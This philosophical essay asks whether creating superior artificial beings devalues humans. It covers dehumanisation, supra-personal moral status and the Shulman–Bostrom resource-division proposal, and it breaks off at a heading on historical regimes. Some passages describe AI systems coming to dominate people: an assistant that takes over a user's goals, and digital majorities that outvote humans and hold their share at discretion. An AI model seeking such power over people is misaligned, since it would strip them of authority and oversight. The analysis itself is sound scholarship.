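# Whether creating human-like artificial beings devalues people: artificial superiors and the risk of oppression

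## The argument in steps, and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now converse, write and reason well enough that some writers fear for the standing of human beings beside them. This fear differs from worries about lost jobs or machines that escape control. They reason that if people build artificial beings in their own likeness and come to regard those beings as superior to themselves, ordinary human beings will be valued less and will be easier to dominate. They often point to regimes that declared some people less than human before or while subjugating them.

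Much of the recent argument is religious. In March 2026 the International Theological Commission, a Vatican body, published a document on transhumanism (the belief that technology should overcome the biological limits of human life) and posthumanism (which questions whether there is a human form worth preserving). According to Aleteia's *Where are you going, humanity?* (2026), the Commission holds that posthumanism makes the boundary between humans and machines fluid and starts from a radical devaluation of the human. Pope Leo XIV drew on the document for his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published that May. The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a secular version of the argument in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. She objects to the word "superhuman" because she thinks that applying it to machines devalues human agency and blurs the difference between minds and the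 tools that mirror them. Others disagree with all of these writers. They think the danger lies in power, and they doubt that it matters whether the party claiming superiority is a machine or a human.

Put as steps, the argument runs:

1. People create beings that resemble them and exceed them in capacities that people value.
2. People, institutions or the beings themselves rank those beings above humans.
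3. The ranking lowers the moral status or the social standing of humans.
4. Lowered standing makes humans easier to dominate.

Each of these steps is a claim that one thing tends to follow from another, not that it must, so all the steps together can be no more probable than the least probable one.

### From capacity to rank

Step 1, that the machines exceed us in something we value, is the least controversial. Tomer Persico, writing about the encyclical in Persuasion's *What the Pope Is Telling Us*, takes for granted that artificial agents are much more capable than humans in certain respects. *Artificial Persons*, a philosophical paper of July 2026, describes current systems as having what look like higher faculties strikingly similar to ours, including the apparent capacity to be reasonable and rational. Whether the systems experience anything remains in dispute. Vallor calls an AI tool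 "dark inside", while others argue for sentience in AI systems as they do in animals.

The choice of capacities matters. Vallor quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and OpenAI's charter, which measures general intelligence by economically valuable work. Neither mentions activities such as playing with a child. In her view, people have already been devalued by the time anyone announces that a machine has outperformed them, because whoever announces it already assumes that being human consists of completing tasks.

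A machine can exceed people at a task without ranking above them. Vallor points out that cheetahs run faster than any person, yet nobody calls them superhuman. A better score implies a higher rank only on the assumption that worth rises with the capacity being scored. Persico's essay explains this most clearly. He argues that if human dignity rests on intelligence or reason, a more intelligent system has the stronger claim to dignity, and "speciesist", the word some AI enthusiasts use for people who favour humans, becomes an argument as well as an insult. People who think worth is unearned (Persico himself appeals to the creation of humans in the image of God) don't put it on a scale where a machine could overtake them. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) adds that cognitive achievement is the attribute that has made humans feel superior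 to other life. Anyone who has ranked humans above pigs on that ground has little basis for objecting when a machine uses the same standard to rank itself above humans.

Rank can also mean authority, without implying greater worth. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) mention the Albanian government's claim to have appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement, which the government described as part of its anti-corruption reforms. The appeal was impartiality, and an Albanian could approve of the appointment without thinking the software worthier than a citizen. From here on, an *artificial superior* is an artificial being that ranks above humans in worth, authority or both, whether in its own view or in people's.

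### Moral status and social standing

According to step 3, both moral status and social standing would fall. Ordinary speech doesn't distinguish the two, but they can differ greatly. A being's *moral status* is how much its interests and claims count for its own sake, whatever anyone believes about it. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the familiar ranking, in which it is worse to kill a human than a dog, a frog or a tree, and most philosophers hold that nothing matters more than a human, so they call human moral status "full". *Social standing* is how other people and institutions in fact regard and treat a being. A slave has the same moral status as the slaveholder but almost no social standing, and that difference is much of what is wrong with slavery.

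Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto reject the distinction. They treat all personhood, including moral personhood, as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer because doing so solves problems. If they are right, a community that withdrew the bundle from some humans would lower the only status those humans had, which makes step 3 easier to establish and much more alarming. But it also becomes hard to explain how the community would be mistaken about those humans. Keeping the two terms separate also helps prevent readers from inferring how much people matter from surveys of beliefs or laws alone.

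The same paper uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect to clarify what a fall in standing would have to involve. Appraisal respect is esteem for excellence, and a tennis player can lose it by behaving badly on court. Recognition respect means giving a fact about someone, such as the fact that she is a person, its proper weight when deciding how to act. A chess champion who loses to a program may lose a little appraisal respect, but nobody concludes that it is now acceptable to imprison him. The argument depends on a fall in recognition respect, but much of the talk about machines surpassing us shows at most that appraisal respect might fall.

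### Three claims inside step 3

"The ranking lowers people" can mean three things, and they call for quite different evidence.

The claim that artificial beings would devalue people can be an ethical one, that human moral status would really fall. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a review of research on the subject, suggests that if artificial beings had a higher moral status than ours, they might have a legitimate claim to scarce resources before humans, who might have to go without. If they had such a claim and there were only enough electricity for the machines or a city, the machines ought to get it, and the people left without power would have no just complaint. Those people would still count for as much as they did before, and would lose only because something else counted for more. Their status would have fallen relative to the machines'. An absolute fall would need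 a further premise, and it is hard to see what that would be. Schwitzgebel raises a doubt about the relative fall as well. We do not give extra moral consideration to people who are more rational or feel more joy, so moral status may depend on passing a threshold, in which case a vastly superior mind would be our equal in moral status. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could have a higher moral status than humans do.

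The claim that human-like artificial beings devalue people can be psychological, meaning that people would come to think worse of one another. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study of how people make sense of AI, includes a participant, Sergio, who responded to the topic of sentient robots by saying that some people seem so disconnected in what they think and say that he wonders whether they are automatons. His remark illustrates the attitude, but it isn't evidence of a trend, and he may have thought this long before he used a chatbot. Vallor describes something similar from her lectures. When she explains that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of language, someone is likely to answer, in all seriousness, "But so are we."

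The claim that people would be devalued can also mean that courts, employers, banks and states would protect them less. Leibo and colleagues imagine a world so full of convincing fakes that a person must pass a biometric scan to vote, reach a bank account or sign a document. Being verifiable comes to matter more than being a good friend or a trusted community leader. Poor people might sell their credentials to wealthy AI systems, and others might then treat the poor as less authentic than the rich. This could happen without anyone despising anyone, because officials would have replaced the demanding social practice of treating people with dignity by a technical check that each person is unique.

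Each of these can happen without the others. Institutions can withdraw protection while people still think well of their neighbours, attitudes can worsen while the law stays the same, and both can deteriorate while moral status is unchanged. Most of us would say the last of these happened under the regimes that classed some humans as subhuman, whose victims lost their standing and their protection but mattered as much as ever. The comparison with those regimes, which gives the argument much of its force, can therefore support the psychological and institutional claims but has no bearing on the ethical one.

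### Two forms of dehumanisation, two routes to devaluation

*Dehumanisation* means regarding or treating people as less than human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) explains that some theorists identify it with treatment that harms someone's humanity, others with the thought that someone is less than human, and some with a combination of the two. On the first view, the biometric bureaucracy described above could dehumanise people even if nobody thought they were less than human.

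In an influential psychological model, Nick Haslam and colleagues distinguish two forms of dehumanisation. Animalistic dehumanisation likens people to animals by denying them, to some degree, the traits we regard as uniquely human: rationality, civility, refinement, maturity and moral sensibility. Mechanistic dehumanisation likens people to objects or robots by denying them traits we regard as part of human nature even where animals share them, such as warmth, openness, agency and emotional depth.

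The machines themselves could devalue people in two ways. In *elevation*, people place machines above humans, as in Persico's warning about a dignity that rests on intelligence. In *likeness*, the line between machines and people blurs, so people start to apply their views of machines to humans too. The Commission's remark about a fluid boundary belongs here, as does the blunter complaint in First Things' *AI Machines* that advocating rights for machines diminishes the unique value of human life. Elevation might contribute to the animalistic form, since people would look dim and unreasonable beside the machine, and likeness might contribute to the mechanistic form, but this is only a guess that experiments could prove wrong.

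Writers often combine the two routes. Vallor does so deliberately, because she thinks the word "superhuman" means "human, but more so", which implies both a resemblance and a ranking. But either route can occur alone. The Albanian procurement minister is a case of elevation in authority, and would be one even if nobody ever mistook the software for a person. An example of likeness without elevation is the story, retold by Leibo and colleagues, of the American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who gave their units' Packbots (small military robots) names and battlefield promotions, mourned them, and risked their own lives to protect them. The soldiers knew the robots could not suffer, and there is no sign that they thought the robots superior.

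Likeness and elevation need different remedies. Making machines look and sound less human would reduce likeness but not elevation, since a faceless system can still outrank everyone. Refusing to rank worth by intelligence addresses elevation, but the machines would still resemble people.

*Artificial Persons* complicates the likeness route in another way. The paper separates beings whose interests we must weigh from persons, whom we must respect as equals, and it sets human sentience and human moral powers as the standard for personhood. A machine that met this standard would resemble us in the respects that matter, so people who saw no clear line between it and us would be right. The remaining worry would be whether admitting new equals dilutes what existing ones have, as Leibo and colleagues suspect it could.

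### Domination, and the reply from power

*Domination* means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other uses it. A slave with a kind master is still dominated. By this definition, a machine or the company that runs it could dominate people without harming them.

Step 4 rests on the idea that standing protects people from such power. Leibo and colleagues make this point in terms of dignity, arguing that once people can describe a group as a mere means, such as a tool for a project or an obstacle to a plan, they can very easily justify making it suffer. Scholars disagree about how much such descriptions cause cruelty and how much they excuse it afterwards. Domination may also arise without anyone, including the person dominated, ranking that person lower. The same paper describes a person who lets an AI assistant handle her schedule, then her emails, and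 eventually her goals, until she only approves plans that the AI has initiated.

Those who reply from power accept that claims to superiority are dangerous but deny that artificial beings are the source of the danger. Every oppressor who has claimed a natural right to rule was human. Slaveholders, conquerors and racial states ranked other people beneath themselves without any machine above them, and the ranking became lethal because nobody could check their power. A *self-declared superior* is a person, group or machine that claims a right to rule others because it is better than they are. Whether it is human or artificial, it is as dangerous as its power is unchecked. A machine that outthinks everyone but commands no one therefore threatens nobody's freedom, while a mediocre man with an army and a theory of his own greatness does. Alarm about the machines may also distract the public from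 the people who own them.

Some of the material already cited supports this reply. Vallor herself writes that attempts to devalue the humane parts of life are nothing new and that AI is "just a new excuse", and she traces the habit to industrialists who wanted workers to see themselves as flawed, replaceable machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports evidence that belief in human superiority over animals drives dehumanisation, which is a difficulty for any plan to protect people by insisting that they are superior to machines. The reply's weak point is its historical premise, because until now only humans could have been oppressors. History therefore shows that oppression can occur without artificial superiors, but not whether they would make it worse.

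### Which evidence bears on which step

Tests of what AI systems can do bear on step 1, even if nobody ever settles whether the systems have experiences. The relevant evidence for step 2 is statements by people who would welcome machine successors, and cases in which institutions give machines authority over people. Whether the ranking in step 2 would be correct is a question for moral philosophy. So is the ethical claim in step 3, because no experiment could show that human moral status had fallen.

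Testing the psychological claim in step 3 requires controlled experiments that compare how people judge other humans after meeting human-like machines and after meeting something else. An anecdote like Sergio's cannot separate the machine's effect from the opinions he already held. The institutional claim can be tested by examining laws and the record of AI systems in use for protections that people had and then lost. The evidence for step 4 must come from history and the psychology of dehumanisation. The order of events is crucial there, because contempt that follows conquest cannot have caused it. Assessing the reply from power requires comparing human and artificial rulers, but only human rulers have a long record.

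## Whether a being could have higher moral status than a person

The ethical version of step 3 works only if something could have a higher moral status than a person. If nothing could, machines could not lower our moral status by having a higher one, and people could lose only other things to them, such as standing, legal protection or electricity. Philosophers call a moral status above that of persons *supra-personal*, and they first debated it in connection with drugs, genetic changes and implants that might enhance human beings. Most of what they said also applies to machines, though some of it depends on where the superior beings come from.

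The best-known image of this worry comes from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who asked in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) what would happen to political rights once we could breed "some people with saddles on their backs, and others with boots and spurs". Thomas Jefferson had written, days before he died in 1826, that the mass of mankind was not born with saddles on their backs for a favoured few to ride. Jefferson meant that nobody is born with a right to rule, and Fukuyama feared that biotechnology might give some people that right. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, grants that readers may find the picture far-fetched, and remarks that an evil mastermind would do better to build drones than to breed soldiers. The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas also quotes Fukuyama's line in a 2013 paper on supra-personal status. Fukuyama worried that the enhanced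 would enslave everyone else, while Douglas in effect asks whether they might be justified in doing so.

### Personhood as a threshold

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that any being could have higher moral status than a person. In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he treats personhood as a threshold. On the Kantian account he favours, a person is a being that can reason about what to do and take part in mutual accountability, giving reasons to others and answering to theirs. A being with that capacity has the full status of a person, and improving the capacity does not raise its status. Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2013), disagrees with Buchanan but quotes his view that improving someone's practical rationality would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

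This view explains why, as Schwitzgebel observed, better reasoners get no extra moral consideration. In a later exchange with a critic, Buchanan also explained why moral status should depend on whether a being can respond to reasons, not on how well it does so. If someone can respond to reasons, you have to reason with them instead of manipulating them, you need a special justification for coercing them, and you can hold them responsible for what they do. These are large differences in how to treat a being, and Buchanan couldn't see what comparable further difference would follow from responding to reasons *very well*.

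Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, defends equality as a status without degrees in *One Another's Equals* (2017). He borrows the idea of a range property from John Rawls. Some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Similarly, people's powers of reasoning, love and moral choice vary, but their equality depends only on being within the range. Waldron also notes that older legal systems sorted human beings into kinds, such as slaves, serfs and nobles, each with its own rights for life. Modern law still treats bankrupts and children differently, but those are conditions anyone can be in, and there is only one kind of human being.

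Waldron chose Hastings Rashdall, an Oxford philosopher and theologian, as his main opponent. Rashdall wrote in 1907 that the well-being of great numbers of Chinese and black people might have to give way so that a smaller number of white people could live a higher life. Supra-personal status would permit a trade-off very similar in form. The resemblance is a reason to examine the arguments for such status closely, but it doesn't refute them, since Rashdall was wrong about the people he was ranking and a philosopher could be right about some other being.

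The circle analogy works well against anyone who would rank humans by intelligence, but it helps less against a being far outside the human range. Waldron thinks human equality is a high status that separates us from other animals, so his view already includes a boundary that lesser beings fall outside. The analogy doesn't rule out a still higher status with a boundary that excludes humans.

### Rungs above persons

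Agar makes the same point with a distinction he takes from Douglas. Beyond a *strong* threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacities affects moral status, while beyond a *weak* threshold, moderate improvements make no difference but much larger ones could. Agar illustrates this with a Spanish school that tests applicants and places them in introductory, intermediate or advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability, but only a big enough improvement would move one of them to the advanced class. If "moderate" covers the whole range of human ability above the minimum, then all human beings have equal moral status, and a being with much greater capacities might still have a higher status.

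The argument is valid, but it shows only that human equality doesn't rule out a higher status. Weak thresholds also raise a problem. *Weak transhumanism* defends reaching radical enhancement through a series of enhancements, each moderate compared with the agent's own baseline. If moderate improvements never change anyone's status, no step in the series does, yet the last generation would outrank the first. Douglas lets a threshold be a region instead of a point, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The same problem would arise for a long series of software versions.

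Buchanan thinks that anyone who believes in a moral status higher than a person's faces a dilemma. If they give up the idea that status depends on reaching a threshold of ability, there are indefinitely many statuses, one for each degree of ability, and the better reasoners among us already rank above the rest. If they keep thresholds, they should say where the next one is, which nobody has done.

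Agar replies that if the higher status comes from a cognitive capacity, beings without that capacity shouldn't expect to be able to describe it. He argues that anyone who properly understands a form of reasoning can do it, if only haltingly, just as someone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof with pencil and paper. If we could describe the reasoning that makes a being a "post-person" (Agar's term, following Buchanan, for a being with higher moral status than a person), we would be post-persons ourselves, though not very capable ones. We would therefore be unable to say what qualifies a being for the higher status whether or not such a status exists.

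Agar says it still seems absurd to him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians say so. He would likewise defer to sincere beings much cleverer than we are about moral status, and he offers an inductive argument about what they would say. Many philosophers recognise three levels of moral status: rocks have zero, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. All three lie within the range of minds we know. Practical reasoning has no known upper limit (Agar compares it to mathematics, and contrasts it with English, which one could in principle know perfectly), so a vast range of possible minds lies above ours. He thinks it would be surprising if that range contained no new level of moral status. He considers this induction stronger than the one behind the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, because he has three cases and the search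 extrapolates from a single inhabited planet.

Three cases are still very few, and they do not form the pattern he needs. Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and persons differ from sheep, on Buchanan's account, because they can give and answer reasons. Each step brings a wholly new capacity, and nobody has observed a step that came from having much more of an existing one. So the induction offers some support for the claim that a being with an unknown new capacity could have higher moral status than persons, but hardly any for the claim that a much more intelligent reasoner would.

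Schwitzgebel distinguishes a quantitative and a qualitative route to superhuman moral status. On the quantitative route, a being has far more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality or the capacity to flourish in friendship and play. If all beings above some threshold have equal status, he thinks it would need so much more that the difference became one of kind, or enough more to deserve greater weight in practice despite that equality. On the qualitative route, a being has some property, Z, that we lack and cannot conceive of, as a sea turtle cannot conceive of cryptocurrency. People can dismiss Z if they think moral standing rests on a single thing, such as the capacity for pleasure and pain, but if they think it rests on several, they have no clear reason to believe that humans have them all. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep Z in mind as a possibility,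 but it doesn't help estimate how likely Z is.

The bioethicist David Wasserman objected to this deference. He thought Agar's faith that experts can discover moral truths by reasoning, as they do mathematical truths, was extreme even for a moral realist, someone who believes that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. Agar relies on the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that true moral claims are those we would accept if we were ideally rational and informed. Wasserman pointed out that Smith's own evidence is much more modest, consisting of the gradual agreement people have reached about slavery, the rights of workers and women, and democracy. He also doubted that cognitively enhanced beings would conclude in good faith that they had a higher moral status than we do.

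Smith's examples pose another problem for Agar because in each one, people came to reject a ranking they had once accepted. If past moral progress is a guide to what wiser beings would think, it suggests that they would recognize fewer moral ranks than we do. A defender of animals could say that they would also give sheep a higher moral status than we do.

Agar's argument also depends heavily on his condition that the superior beings be sincere. By his own account we couldn't follow their reasons, so we couldn't tell a being with higher status from one that merely claimed it, and a being without that status would have a strong motive to claim it.

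### Rank and protection in numbers

A supra-personal being might have higher moral status than a person by being more inviolable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes full moral status as including a very stringent presumption against destroying a being or experimenting on it, but such a presumption can have exceptions. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks it permissible to sacrifice a few nuclear power workers if that is the only way to stop a reactor from destroying a town. He concludes that persons are highly but not absolutely inviolable, which leaves room for a being that is more inviolable. People who think it always wrong to kill the innocent will disagree, and on their view nothing could be more inviolable than a person.

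McMahan supposes that saving some number of innocent people would justify sacrificing one. Say that number is 1,000, an arbitrary figure used here for illustration. A reactor is about to destroy a settlement of 900 people, and killing one worker would save them. Since 900 is fewer than 1,000, killing her would be wrong. Now suppose one supra-personal being moves into the settlement.

Perhaps the newcomer is special in that it takes more to justify killing it. McMahan illustrates this higher inviolability with a being whose sacrifice would be right only if 10,000 persons were in danger. But suppose the worker's death would save 900 other lives as well as the newcomer's, and the newcomer's life counts as only one more. The total is then 901, and killing her is as wrong as it was before. She has fallen in rank, because she is no longer at the top of the scale, but she has lost nothing else.

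Or perhaps its life weighs more when it is the one in danger. If it counts as 100 persons, the total comes to 1,000, and killing the worker becomes permissible. Nothing about her has changed, and it would still take 1,000 ordinary people to justify killing her for their sake alone. But an act that would have wronged her before no longer does. She has lost some of her *immunity to permissible harm*, the protection a being has against being harmed or sacrificed for somebody else's good. Her fall in rank leads to this loss only if a being with a greater claim not to be killed also has a greater claim to be saved. Many people would find that assumption natural, but it is an intuition and does not follow from the meaning of "higher status".

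If enhancement raised one person to a higher moral status, that change alone could leave others worse off in one kind of case. Suppose an emergency requires one victim from among ten people, who draw lots, so that each has a 10 per cent chance of dying. If one of the ten has become supra-personal through enhancement and the others must leave him out of the draw, each of the remaining nine has a chance of about 11 per cent. If a supra-personal machine instead joins the ten and is left out of the draw, their chances stay at 10 per cent.

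Agar concedes that if emergencies like these stayed rare, ordinary people might not lose much, and scientific progress might make up for what they lost. He fears what he calls supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit instead of averting a disaster. We don't currently allow such sacrifices among persons. For example, doctors may not perform lethal experiments on people, however many patients a cure would help. Agar considers two explanations for this. One is that persons can reason, which would remain true whoever else existed. The other is that persons have the highest moral status of everyone involved. If that is the reason, creating post-persons would by itself make us available for their experiments, because we would no longer have the highest status.

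This is the additional premise that an absolute fall in human status would need, because it makes our protection depend on our rank. Agar supports it with another induction: we feed carrots to rabbits and accept painful, lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to treat human diseases, so gaps in status seem to permit sacrificing the lower for the benefit of the higher. But these cases fit the other explanation equally well. If the capacity for practical reason is what protects persons from medical experiments, monkeys lack the protection because they lack the capacity, and we would keep both if someone cleverer arrived. The argument also depends on the experiments on monkeys being permissible, which many people who have thought about animals deny. Even on Agar's view the change is limited, since he says it would still be a serious mistake to sacrifice one ordinary person for the benefit of other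 ordinary persons.

The protections at stake include political participation as well as survival. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, offers a political example. Most people think adults may set up democratic institutions that children cannot vote in and that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand. By the same reasoning, beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might be entitled to introduce arrangements too complicated for us, which would exclude us from important political decisions. The analogy is uncomfortable, and not everyone accepts the exclusions it starts from. It also does not depend on supra-personal status, since children have the same moral status as their parents and cannot vote because of a difference in ability. Children eventually outgrow that difference, but ordinary humans would remain less able than such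 beings.

### Whether it would be wrong to create such beings

Agar believes that the loss of protection makes it wrong to create post-persons. He assumes an orderly transition in which post-persons don't abuse their power and give ordinary people exactly the treatment they deserve. People who were sacrificed could then have no complaint against the post-persons, only against whoever had chosen to create them. Agar describes post-persons as "especially morally needy" because their needs would come before ours, but we have no obligation to create them, and if we don't, they will have no needs. He also doubts that we would get much in return, and compares our position to that of rhesus monkeys, which contribute to research on Parkinson's disease although any expensive treatment that results goes to every human patient before a monkey.

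In defending enhancement against this worry, Buchanan doubts that supra-personal beings are possible. He also thinks that a view based on respect would protect ordinary people whatever beings emerged, since everyone who passes the threshold of personhood is equal. Douglas argues in a 2013 paper that this defence fails. Buchanan's doubt depends on a strong threshold, but our belief in human equality supports a weak one just as well. A being can also keep its status and still lose immunity, as the worker at the reactor did when the newcomer arrived, because immunity depends partly on who else is there to be saved.

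Douglas then offers a different defence. He accepts that status enhancements might leave the unenhanced with less immunity to permissible harm, but he argues that they need not worsen the overall distribution of immunity across beings. The invented numbers from the reactor case can illustrate his argument. If ten people in a hundred were enhanced, those ten would gain a great deal of immunity, because killing any of them would now require that 10,000 persons be in danger. The other ninety would lose some immunity. They would keep their old protection where only ordinary lives are at stake, but ten supra-personal lives, at 100 each, would now be enough to justify killing one of the ninety.

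Whether that is worse depends on whether we assess the overall distribution of immunity or the effect on the ninety. The distribution is more unequal than before, but it was already very unequal when persons had so much more immunity than monkeys, and few people who object to post-persons object to that. For the ninety, the change is simply a loss, and they may not care that others now have the immunity they lost. Douglas's defence is persuasive to the extent that one thinks about morality from no particular person's point of view. It is also weaker for machines than for enhanced humans. The ten people in the example already existed and benefited from the change, whereas a new machine with a high degree of immunity would have missed nothing if nobody had built it.

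He takes up that difficulty in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), a direct reply to Agar. He first points out a flaw in the analogy with monkeys. Monkeys may well be worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat them, and Agar has stipulated that post-persons would never mistreat us. The right comparison is with a world where humans treated animals only in justified ways, and it is not obvious that animals would be worse off there than in a world without humans. That would depend on how much compensation is owed for morally permissible harms, which Agar doesn't discuss.

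Douglas adds that creating post-persons might not be wrong even if it left us worse off overall, because their lives could be good enough to outweigh our loss. He imagines a godlike observer considering a world with all the present animals but no persons. Adding persons would make the animals' lives worse and leave them more vulnerable to being sacrificed, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it is not at all clear that the observer would be wrong to add them.

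Most people will probably share that judgement about the godlike observer. But when we decide whether to build our superiors, we are in the position of the animals, except that we have a say. Agar's conclusion can survive the example if a group may give some priority to its own members when nobody's existing rights are at stake, but is otherwise hard to defend. The disagreement over creating post-persons is largely about whether a group may do this, and neither side can easily argue the other out of its intuitions. Wasserman also questioned whether demanding needs are enough to make creating a being wrong.

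Nick Bostrom's paper *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) argues that human and posthuman dignity are compatible, and that giving dignity to one group does not require taking it from another. Western societies once reserved full moral status for a small group, then extended it to men without property, to women and to people who were not white. Bostrom sees no reason why it could not also be extended to posthumans. He also notes that peaceful societies already include people of very different abilities, and that adding people with greater abilities need not lead to enslavement or genocide.

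Bostrom's argument is good against the claim that admitting new equals must in itself lower the status of the existing ones. (Whether equal rights for machines would legally disadvantage people is a separate, more practical question.) It doesn't answer Agar, who was writing about beings with a higher moral status than persons. If Bostrom's posthumans have the same dignity as we do, they are not post-persons in Agar's sense. If they have more, his examples don't show what would happen to us, because in all of them people joined an existing status and nobody was placed above it.

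### Strong claims without higher status

Clarke and Savulescu (2021) note that a few scholars seem to assume that full moral status is the only level. Douglas has explained why this assumption, which may appeal to people who dislike the idea of supra-personal status, would not protect us. We might owe one being more than another because its interests matter more, in which case it has higher status. We might also owe it more because it has more interests, or stronger ones, even if the two are equal in status. In either case, a health service might rightly deny ordinary people basic treatment in order to provide sophisticated treatment for someone else. Douglas adds that the wish to avoid this outcome is not evidence about moral status, because our reasons for it are selfish.

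Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the same division to artificial minds. A *super-patient* has superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more than the same interests in a human. A *super-beneficiary* is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Super-patients are controversial for the reasons that divide Buchanan and Agar, although Shulman and Bostrom mention that the philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks they are possible, because the psychological capacities behind human status can exist to a superhuman degree. The case for super-beneficiaries needs only the much weaker assumption that a digital mind could be conscious and count for as much as a human. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require everyone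 to be sacrificed to it.

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which a digital mind might benefit more from resources than a human does. Some are speculative, such as pleasures more intense than any brain can produce. Others are fairly mundane. Software is easy to copy, and it can run fast enough that a mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. A digital mind might also need less energy than a human. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. In a shortage, an impartial person would then have a strong reason to favour the digital minds, even if they had the same moral status as humans.

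Familiar egalitarian principles would then disadvantage humans. Under a universal basic income with equal payments, a fast-growing population of digital minds would push the payment down towards what a digital mind needs to live on, which may be less than a human needs. If each person had one vote, the digital majority would control taxes and property law. Shulman and Bostrom point out that simple utilitarianism would require us to hand everything over to digital minds and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful. Some successionists welcome this conclusion.

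Their own proposal is a compromise. They compare three ways of dividing the world's resources:

| Policy | Share for super-beneficiaries | Share for humans |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 100% |
| B | 100% | none |
| C | 99.99% | 0.01% |

For someone who wants as much total well-being as possible, policy C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. For ordinary humans, they suggest, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as A, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. If the economy grew ten-thousandfold, even one part in ten thousand of it would equal everything humanity has now. Since C is nearly as good as each side's favourite, both sides have reason to accept a greater chance of C in exchange for a smaller chance of A or B.

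The arithmetic is persuasive for goods of which people can have enough. Someone with a house, good doctors and free time may not much mind that the rest of the galaxy belongs to others. But the arithmetic doesn't work for political power, because 0.01 per cent of the votes is useless for most purposes. People might live well with that share, but only at the discretion of others, however benevolent. Policy C therefore protects people's welfare but leaves them little authority. The 90 per cent figure is also a guess about what people value, and those who care about deciding their own future might put it far lower.

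Shulman and Bostrom consider privileging humans over digital minds, but warn that similar doctrines have been used to justify oppressing many human groups. They prefer rules that we would accept for ourselves. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would surely limit births or require a deposit for each child's upkeep. If people could copy themselves, constitutions would stop them from winning elections with their copies, perhaps by making each original and its copies share one vote. Applying such rules to digital minds too would leave their moral status equal to ours while limiting the power they could gain from their numbers.

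Such rules assume that we could count the minds. Schwitzgebel's remaining route to superhuman standing depends on cases where we can't. Artificial persons might overlap, merge, divide or run partly independent copies of themselves. He imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred and later partly recombine. The principle of one person, one vote doesn't settle how many votes it should have, and it might deserve to count as one person for some purposes and as more for others. Its standing would then be partly superhuman because it is hard to count, even if it didn't surpass us in any other way. Buchanan's threshold can't exclude this possibility, because it determines who counts as a person but not how many persons there are.

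Another option is not to build super-beneficiaries. Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries*, accepts that we might have some reason to create them, as a utilitarian who wants more happiness in the world would say, but argues that a stronger duty not to create them overrides it. She models her argument on the case for having fewer children to limit climate change. Digital minds would need rare metals, which are finite and dirty to extract, so an obligation to keep making more of them would exhaust the materials they depend on and damage the environment for everybody. This is in tension with Shulman and Bostrom's premise that digital minds will be cheap to run. Her argument is much weaker if they are right, but if she is right, digital minds would not use resources as efficiently as they suppose. Agar's objection to creating morally needy beings does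 not depend on the price of hardware.

If people built super-beneficiaries and agreed on policy C, they would still have to make the division last. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this is harder than describing a good division, because humans would be relying on it while capable machines outnumbered and outpaced them. They suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, but they worry about whether it is acceptable to engineer anyone's preferences so precisely. Even if it is, the human share would depend on the continued goodwill of the digital minds that held the other 99.99 per cent.

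## Regimes that ranked some people above others

Many people have lived under regimes that left them at the discretion of other humans who claimed to outrank them. Humans who lived on a small share of the world's wealth at the discretion of cleverer minds would be in a similar position, and writers who fear artificial superiors often cite the worst of those regimes. Five cases make a good test of the comparison because they differ in who ranked people and on what grounds.

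| Case | Ranked highest | Ranked lowest | Stated ground | What fixed the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish America | Spaniards | Indigenous peoples | Reason, virtue and religion | Conquest and forced labour |
| United States | White people | Black people | Race | Slave codes and court rulings |
| Nazi racial policy | "Aryans" | Jews, Roma and Slavs | Descent | The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 |
| Nazi killing of disabled people | The healthy and productive | Disabled and mentally ill people | Ability | A secret authorisation from Hitler |
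| Rwanda under Belgium | Tutsi | Hutu and Twa | Supposed race | Chiefs' posts and identity cards |

In each case it also matters whether the doctrine came before the subjugation, because a doctrine that came afterwards could at most have helped to maintain it.

### Natural slaves, from Greece to Valladolid

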